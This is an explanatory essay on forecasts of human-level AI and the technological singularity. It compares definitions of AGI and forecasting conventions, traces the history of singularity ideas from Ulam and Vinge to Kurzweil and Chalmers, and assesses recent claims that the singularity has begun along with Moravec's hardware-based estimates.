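# When Human-Level AI Will Arrive and How Cheap It Will Be: Singularitarian Forecasts and Their Shifts Since 2020

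## What do these forecasts predict, and what counts as human-level AI?

Singularitarians are people who expect a technological singularity and treat its timing as a practical question. They usually define the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which, they argue, present ways of predicting the future will fail. They are best known for forecasting the year by which machines will match people across most intellectual work, a level of ability often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect AGI to arrive a little before the singularity.

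The forecast has a second part that gets less attention: human-level AI arrives at a certain time, probably on expensive machines, and then becomes cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec made both predictions at once in 1988. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's account of its own model and of earlier ones, Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. The twenty years in between are a forecast about price, or how long a household would wait for something only a large institution could afford at first. (Moravec had moved the main date to 2040 by 1999.)

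Forecasting platforms, modelling groups and surveys of AI researchers now publish dates for human-level AI, and the forecasters need not be singularitarians. The dates range from 2027 to the next century. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress, but a good deal comes from forecasters predicting different things.

### Existence, cost parity and wide use

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers and included questions about 39 tasks. It defined a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. A task can therefore count as feasible even if nobody has built the system and running it would cost many times a human wage.

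AI reaches cost parity when it does a piece of work for no more than a human worker would be paid for it. Suppose a lab demonstrates a system that can do everything a tax accountant does but uses $2,000 of computing per hour. If an accountant earns $50 an hour, the cost has to fall fortyfold to reach parity, even though the capability already exists.

Wide use can come later still. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a team of forecasters with a strong record, pointed out that an AI able to pass a demanding Turing test might have no economic impact, perhaps because of regulation or because it cost too much to replace human labor. AI can also be used heavily for part of an occupation before any system can do all of it. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that, on Anthropic's internal index, Claude models led 26% of the company's measured model research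 and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with researchers setting the tasks and supervising.

A forecast of "AGI by 2035" could refer to any of these dates. Readers can usually tell which one from what the forecast's definition of AGI requires about cost.

### The main definitions

AI Impacts asked its respondents about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus a four-part question, and the resulting forecast has become one of the most quoted for AGI. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question under the same title, with the criteria in full. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting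 tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition.

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word "AGI" because people define it so differently. It instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones. The three most relevant here are the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

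| Definition | What the AI must be able to do | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better than human workers, setting aside work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service | Cheaper than human workers at every task |
| Full automation of labor | The work of any occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers in every occupation |
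| Metaculus's AGI question | As one unified system: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test; assemble a complex model car; average 90% on a broad question set, with at least 75% in each subject; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try | None |
| LEAP's AGI | As a commercial product: outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | Inference (running the trained model) costs at most five times the equivalent human labor |
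| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project | Uses 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of the project's AI research and development, with judgment equal to its top human researcher | Uses 1% of the project's computing power, and up to 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; in the group's model, automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Can do any 10% of those jobs on half of the country's AI computing power |

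HLMI is a demanding standard because AI must be able to do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the AI need not be in wide use, but it must still be cheaper. Later accounts tend to drop the cost requirement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers organization, has "better or more cheaply", and the AI Futures Project quotes a version about "outperforming humans in every possible task". Under either wording, a machine that outperformed every worker would qualify even if it cost a thousand times the worker's wage. The survey's combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, which people often cite as the researchers' date for AGI, although the quoted definition, read literally, covers only AGI that is already cheaper than human workers.

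Respondents may not have read the definition of HLMI literally. Respondents to the same survey did not give even odds of full automation of labor until 2116, sixty-nine years after HLMI. 80,000 Hours finds this gap hard to explain, since occupations are just bundles of tasks, and wonders whether respondents pictured some jobs staying human or did not think the questions through. It seems unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of a survey question when rewording it changes the answer this much.

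LEAP's standard is stricter than requiring only that a system exist, but looser than requiring it to cost no more than a human. If a professional costs $50 an hour, a system that costs $250 an hour still qualifies. The standard leaves out physical work, which makes it less demanding than HLMI's. It also compares systems with how professionals performed in 2025, so it will not rise as professionals get better tools. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so they are partly predicting expert opinion.

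Metaculus's question has no cost condition, and a single good demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car. The question can resolve on a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. That makes it the closest of these definitions to a date when human-level AI first exists, but its conditions are a doubtful test of that capability. 80,000 Hours considers the question too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and also too loose, because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas. An AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. As the commenter on the Samotsvety forecast also pointed out, judges in a Turing test might find ways to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy.

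Metaculus also runs a question on "weakly general" AI. In October 2025 its forecasters expected that milestone in August 2027 and the four-part version in October 2033. Similar numbers of people had answered each question (about 1,700 and 1,800), so most of the six-year gap probably comes from the different definitions.

The AI Futures milestones follow the order in which the group expects AI to take over AI research. An Automated Coder writes and runs the experiments. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a plainer test for SAR, which is whether a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than keep the best human team in the world with no AI.

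These milestones limit computing power instead of price. That makes sense for the two research milestones, because computing power is often an AI lab's scarcest resource, and a system that used all of it would leave none for experiments. The limit for TED-AI is surprisingly high. If doing a tenth of US remote jobs takes half of the country's AI computing power, doing 95% of them at the same rate would take almost five times what the country has. TED-AI could therefore exist before there was enough hardware to run the copies needed to compete with most remote workers. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as AI that "can automate all white-collar work", but "can" here doesn't mean there would be enough hardware to do all that work at once.

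### How to read a timeline

A timeline is normally a probability distribution over arrival dates, and the single year in a headline is one point from that distribution. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gave a 5% chance to 2026, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 9% to 2029, 7% to 2030 and 5% to 2031, and spread the other 47% over later decades. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster gives an 85% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2031, because that is when the running total first passes 50%.

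Real timelines have this lopsided shape because a future event cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 90% date is more than fifty years after his median, while his 10% date is only five years before it. The earlier dates are often more useful than the median to someone deciding whether to prepare now. 80,000 Hours compares its groups of experts by the year in which each group's forecast reaches a 25% chance.

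*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of a mode that readers took for a median. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explained that the scenario's pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. That median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. At that point, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

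The authors added a note about this to the scenario in November 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and other papers had compared the old modal year with newer figures of a different kind. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of about four years, but counting from the year in the scenario's title would make it eight. A modeller can also produce a date in two ways, either by running the model once with every parameter at its median value or by running it thousands of times with varied parameters and taking the median result. The group warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

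A group's "median forecast" can also mean different things. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. LEAP reports the middle value among its panelists' answers. A minority with very late dates shifts the averaged curve more than the middle answer.

Many forecasts also carry a condition. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, by the panel's definition, would exist before 2100. Panelists then said when they expected it if it did arrive by then, and the experts' answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get overall odds, multiply by 0.8:

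- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

Even odds overall therefore fall somewhere in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 that makes the headline. (This is approximate, because the middle answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

Other conditions concern what people do. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the same post argues urgently for one. If governments or labs did slow down and 2027 passed without a SAR, the forecast would not have been wrong.

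### "AGI 2027"

All of this depends on the forecaster having said what would count. Air Street Capital, an investment firm, publishes an annual review of the field, the *State of AI Report*, which makes predictions and grades them a year later. The 2026 edition, published on October 8, has a page of nine forecasts titled *AI predictions for 2027*. Eight of them describe something an outsider could check, at least roughly, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents, or an AI-led cyberattack stealing the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. The full text of the ninth is "AGI 2027," which doesn't define AGI.

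The State of AI Report (2026) sets its own standard for a prediction: "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". "AGI 2027" has a deadline of sorts, though the next edition will come out almost three months before the end of 2027 if it keeps to its usual October date. The forecast has no threshold, and AGI hardly counts as a named event without a definition.

Suppose that by then one lab has a system that does all of its coding and research, costs more than human staff in most other lines of work, and cannot assemble a model car. The prediction would be a hit on the AI Futures Project's research milestones and a miss by the HLMI standard. On LEAP's definition, the result would depend on the exact costs and on a vote. The report's middle grade, "partial", would not apply, because it is for forecasts that were broadly right but failed a specific condition, and this prediction has no such condition.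 The forecasters grade their own predictions and never edit the wording, so they will have to choose a definition after they know the outcome.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had a milder form of the same problem. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, credits the company for making a prediction but argues that it should be more precise and include intermediate predictions to check along the way. The analysis first has to restate the claim in a testable form, and then gives that version a probability of about 6%.

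## What does "singularity" mean, and why would the future be unpredictable after it?

"Singularity" is an even looser word than "AGI". Some writers use it for a point past which prediction fails, some for a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, and many for any period of very fast technical change. A person can reasonably accept one of these ideas and doubt another, so it helps to know where each came from.

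### How the word got its meanings

The earliest known use of the term is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His sentence leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there to extrapolate to. Both men knew this, but Ulam doesn't develop the comparison, so it is probably safest to read it as a metaphor.

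Von Neumann himself extrapolated freely from history to forecast politics. Ulam describes this as "a sort of analytic continuation," after the mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but it didn't happen.

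The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He predicted that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

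In a 1983 magazine article, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced "singularity" as a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. His fuller account, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is the one most later writers cite. In it he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought AI might bring it about, but so might computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their computers, or biologists improving the human brain. He thought von Neumann, who had used the word earlier, meant ordinary progress, which without superhuman intelligence would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. Vinge also reported that science fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but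 now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses it for a future period, beginning around 2045, when technology will change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He makes this forecast by extrapolating from past progress, especially in computing.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorted these uses into three senses. The loose sense covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers adopted and kept to in *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012), a reply to 26 commentaries. Unlike Vinge's definition, his doesn't require unpredictability, so a singularity in Chalmers's sense could unfold just as forecasters expected.

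### Three schools and their conflicts

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest claim and a strong one. He named one after the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides what is inside from observers outside.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
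|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human intelligence | Vinge |
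| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can raise intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces minds vastly beyond human ones | Good, Yudkowsky |

The modest versions of the three claims support each other, and a person can easily hold them all, but the strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. On the event horizon view, nobody can make that forecast. On the intelligence explosion view, the forecast is far too slow, because human engineers produced the past rate of progress and much faster minds would now be doing the work. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with the event horizon, since "superintelligence will follow quickly" is a prediction about what happens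 after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

People often hold these views together without noticing. A website of Kurzweil's writings republishes Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?*, with an introduction claiming that no current model of reality can predict beyond the singularity. But Kurzweil's method depends on curves that continue through it.

The intelligence explosion has the most developed argument of the three. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean machines of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" to mean machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean machines as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

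The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Good's reasoning doesn't quite establish. A series of machines, each better than the last, can still level off if the gains shrink. Yudkowsky's strong claim addresses this with an idea from nuclear physics, that improvements keep multiplying only if each one leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to a total of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings over a hundred. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine whether the real average is above or below 1.

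Vinge expected faster thinking hardware to bring faster progress. In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for futurists, the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another participant, answered that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's total thinking to make a difference. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would eventually be.

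A more recent paper, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes loops in which AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, and AI will probably automate software work first. If the explosion stalled at the software stage, it could therefore start again once AI had also taken over chip design.

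### What chess shows about prediction

The event horizon has an argument of its own, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the reasoning, which goes like this:

1. Suppose you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
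2. You could then play chess by working out what Deep Blue would do and doing it.
3. You would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all of its moves.

This is a good argument, and it works just as well for engineering or military strategy, but it only rules out predicting every move. Any beginner can foresee that a grandmaster will recapture when their queen is taken, and people can often understand a brilliant move once they have seen it. The argument also doesn't rule out predicting who will win.

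Yudkowsky took up the question of who wins in a later post, *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only pick whatever looks best, so the guesses are the same for both. For Yudkowsky, believing that Kasparov is stronger means expecting the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won, so a single game can count against that belief.

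He compares it to a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't guess any of the turns but still confidently expects to arrive. To have that confidence, the passenger needs to know that the driver wants to get there, can drive and plan well enough, and knows the city.

As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the result, a pattern Arbital calls *Vingean uncertainty*. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that programmers accept this trade-off whenever they build a superhuman chess program, since they can't predict its moves without a machine's help.

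The pattern doesn't require much intelligence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the temperature of the room next week, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Moves can also be hard to predict when the player isn't smarter than the predictor. According to Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, an article about software that predicts human play, Maia, a program designed to predict amateurs' moves, picks the right one about 52% of the time. Difficulty predicting individual moves is therefore not enough to place something beyond an event horizon.

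Chess is also an easy case because the rules fix each player's goal and give both sides the same pieces. If Kasparov had only a king and three pawns against a full set, a decent amateur would beat him. To predict what a superhuman AI would bring about, a forecaster would need to know its goals and resources. Otherwise, chess supports only the rather empty prediction that the AI will probably achieve its goals. The deeper uncertainty about outcomes therefore comes from not knowing the AI's goals or circumstances, which people could in principle learn something about even though they can't out-think it.

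Another possible reason for an event horizon is that AI could be too strange for people to understand. Shanahan (2012) starts from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. On this view, understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture. An AI designed by another AI might share even less with people than a lion does, so they might fail to grasp its goals even if it explained them. But this argument depends on the AI's strangeness, not its intelligence, so it would apply equally to an alien of below-average intelligence. Arbital similarly argues that an AI that searches for solutions where people rarely look could surprise them with its strategies even if it were less capable than they are overall.

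### What survives of the event horizon

Vinge softened his claim in the 1998 debate, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress that was "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that he liked to speculate about the aftermath, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson, who had organized the debate around Vinge's concept, complained that the concept now seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

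The weaker claim, that most but not all of the future would be unpredictable, is much easier to defend. People after the singularity are often compared to insects among humans, and Finney noticed that insects do fairly well. A butterfly has no idea what a person is thinking, but it flies away from large animals, and that crude model works often enough. By the same reasoning, people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds from constraints such as physical limits or competition, but miss nearly everything else.

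How much people would miss depends on how such minds differed from human ones. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a different quality of thought. People could presumably follow a fast human-like mind given enough time, but extra time might not help them follow a strongly superhuman one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

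Putting a date on the singularity is consistent with saying that nobody can see past it, because predicting when it will happen requires different evidence from predicting what follows. Parents can know roughly when a child will be born and have little idea what the child will be doing at forty. Vinge dated the singularity from trends in computer hardware, which he could observe, and made no comparable claim about the world afterwards.

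In practice the combination is harder to sustain. AI can take over much of research before it surpasses people at everything, so the trends used to forecast the date may change before that threshold. The forecast of falling cost has a bigger problem. Moravec's dates left twenty years between human-level AI on supercomputers and on personal computers, which assumes that computers would keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate for two decades after machines could do the engineers' work. An intelligence explosion soon after human-level AI should make the price fall faster, and a strict event horizon would make the price impossible to forecast beyond it.

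### Growth that becomes infinite

In mathematics, "singularity" has a precise meaning that fits the strict sense of the word. Let *x* be some measure of technology and *k* a constant. If technology grows in proportion to its current level,

dx/dt = kx, so x(t) = x₀e^(kt),

where x₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, the kind in a savings account. It has no upper limit, but *x* is finite at every date, and each doubling takes the same time. No point on the curve is special. The "knee" where it seems to turn upward moves when someone redraws the graph on a different scale.

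Now suppose that better technology also speeds up the rate of improvement, so that growth is proportional to the square of the current level:

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t).

As t approaches 1/(k·x₀), the denominator approaches zero and *x* grows without limit. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, this takes ten years.

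| Years | Level if dx/dt = 0.1x | Level if dx/dt = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

On the squared curve, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that a year and a quarter. If the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take exactly ten years in total. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky. In that version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience it. Once AI does the research, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and all the doublings together take four years.

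Real technology would leave this curve well before the end. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics, or just a finite supply of energy, rule out infinite speed, though he thinks the physical limits probably lie far above human ability. More ordinary delays could matter sooner. Suppose the doublings shorten as before, but none can take less than a month because someone has to manufacture a part or wait for an experiment. Once they reach that minimum, technology doubles every month. This growth is still extremely fast, but it is exponential and does not reach infinity at any finite date.

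A date calculated from such a curve is also very sensitive to the exponent. If growth is proportional to x^1.1 instead of x², the same starting values put the infinite point a hundred years away instead of ten, and with an exponent of exactly 1, growth never reaches infinity. Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, used projections of this type, fitted to the long run of history, as one of several reasons to think dangerous AI could arrive within 10 to 20 years. At most, such a projection gives a date by which the old pattern of growth must have broken, which could happen because of superhuman AI or because growth slowed.

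### Claims that it has begun

In 2026 prominent people in AI started to say that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast on July 25, "We are now, like, in the singularity." An invited researcher replied within two weeks in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, the journalist Fanie van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts, who agreed on how to test the claim but disagreed on whether it met the test.

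Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok on October 17. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, published the text under the title "Inside the Event Horizon". He defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. His evidence included:

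- AI's part in solving long-standing mathematical problems, among them the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture
- viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, and drugs in trials that AI had largely designed
- AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely
- Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years

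Three months earlier, Clark had signed a more cautious statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen Nobel laureates backed the statement, which warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Clark among the signatories.

Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Clark's claim is closer to accelerating change. Vinge's singularity begins when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark said AI is now better at software than the vast majority of engineers, which is a lower bar than being better than all of them. In August, researchers at Anthropic were still setting the tasks and supervising the work. Clark's examples do show AI working at the frontier of several sciences. He called the general speed-up of science the most important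 implication, but he expects it "in the coming years".

The lecture also contained a forecast that fits badly with its title. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), Clark said an internal Anthropic model projected that US output would approach $44 trillion by 2030. If the world were already inside Vinge's event horizon, we would have to discard economic models built on past data.

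财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the lecture, defined the singularity in another way, as AI developing too fast for humans to control. It also reported that Clark said AI is still under human control, so by that definition the singularity had not begun.

### What would show that such a claim is true or false?

The answer depends on which school the claim belongs to. The test for an intelligence explosion is whether each round of AI improvement comes sooner than the last while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. If either increased, a lab could get the same result by spending more each year. Fast progress alone wouldn't be enough, because exponential growth can also be fast while its doubling time stays constant.

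Early on, the difference would be very hard to see. In the worked example, the two curves differ by only about 2% after two years, and few measures of AI ability are that precise. Someone who says that the explosion is in its "early stages" may be right, but a graph of progress to date is weak evidence for it. Vinge suggested a sign that would count against his forecast. If the singularity were not coming, he expected hardware improvements to level off because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work.

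An event horizon should show up in forecasters' track records. People who used to do well on questions about technology or the economy a year or two ahead would start doing badly, and they couldn't fix their errors by shifting their forecasts. If they were consistently expecting change to come too slowly, they could recover by predicting faster change, and their errors would be evidence of acceleration instead.

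Clark's claim about science is easier to check because he gave a baseline. He said that for half a century, most countries have needed more and more researchers while research productivity fell. If AI has changed that, useful results per researcher should start to rise across many fields, including those where experiments are slow. Increases in the amount of code written or the number of mathematical problems solved wouldn't be enough to show this.

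The $44 trillion figure can also be checked. 财联社 puts the starting point at just over $30 trillion, so output would have to grow by roughly 10% a year for four years, several times the usual rate for a rich country. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) calls the wider economic payoff uncertain and cites an IMF staff note predicting that infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains. Slow adoption could therefore make the forecast wrong even if AI were transforming laboratories. The forecast also assumes that the technology keeps progressing. It would be a fairer test if Anthropic stated now how much progress it assumes and whether the dollars are adjusted for inflation.

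## Why did singularitarians expect human-level AI within decades, or within one decade?

The best-known early dates for human-level AI came from an argument about hardware. A forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain does and how fast the price of computation is falling, then calculates when a machine as powerful as a brain will become affordable. Forecasts based only on falling hardware prices usually put that date several decades away. To arrive at a single decade, a forecaster also has to include how fast companies are increasing their spending on AI and how fast researchers are learning to get more out of the same computation.

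### Moravec's retina

Moravec came to the argument through robot vision in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), most AI researchers then thought existing computers were fast enough. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, believed that AI still lacked the necessary theory, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. People have argued ever since about whether hardware or ideas limit progress more.

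Moravec's calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) started with the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and robots already did a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second. Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
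3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why Kasparov and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

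The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec thought was needed, but he didn't conclude that human-level AI was close, because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His date is therefore closer to a forecast of cost parity with humans than of the first human-level machine.

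The date depends on how quickly computing power doubles. AI programs typically ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those three rates, AI programs would have enough power in about 2033, 2024 and 2016. Moravec predicted that home computers would have it before 2030.

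When colleagues pointed out that fifty years of AI research had barely produced the intelligence of an insect, he answered that the field had stood still for thirty of those years. Between 1960 and 1990, researchers used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS while the price of that much computing power fell from millions of dollars to $1,000. Once the power available to each program started doubling every year, machines began to recognize speech and drive across country. If he was right, the slow progress before 1990 was poor evidence about what faster computers would do.

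The argument can hold even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is far off. Moravec's estimate rose from a trillion operations per second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. Computers need fewer than seven more doublings in power to make up a hundredfold increase, which delays the date by about seven years at the fastest of his doubling rates and thirteen at the slowest.

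His assumptions about money changed the date more. In 1974 he thought a program on the scale of Apollo could build the hardware in ten years. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to buy a supercomputer for AI, and instead forecast that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough in 2020 or 2030. The 2010 and 2030 dates in his 1988 book were also for hardware only.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

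Vinge relied on the same hardware trend but gave a wider range. In his 1993 essay he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising it within the next thirty.

Vinge also reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people assumed. If so, computers might be short of the brain's power by a factor of about ten billion, and Vinge thought the singularity might never come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar hardware argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) and concluded that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this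 century.

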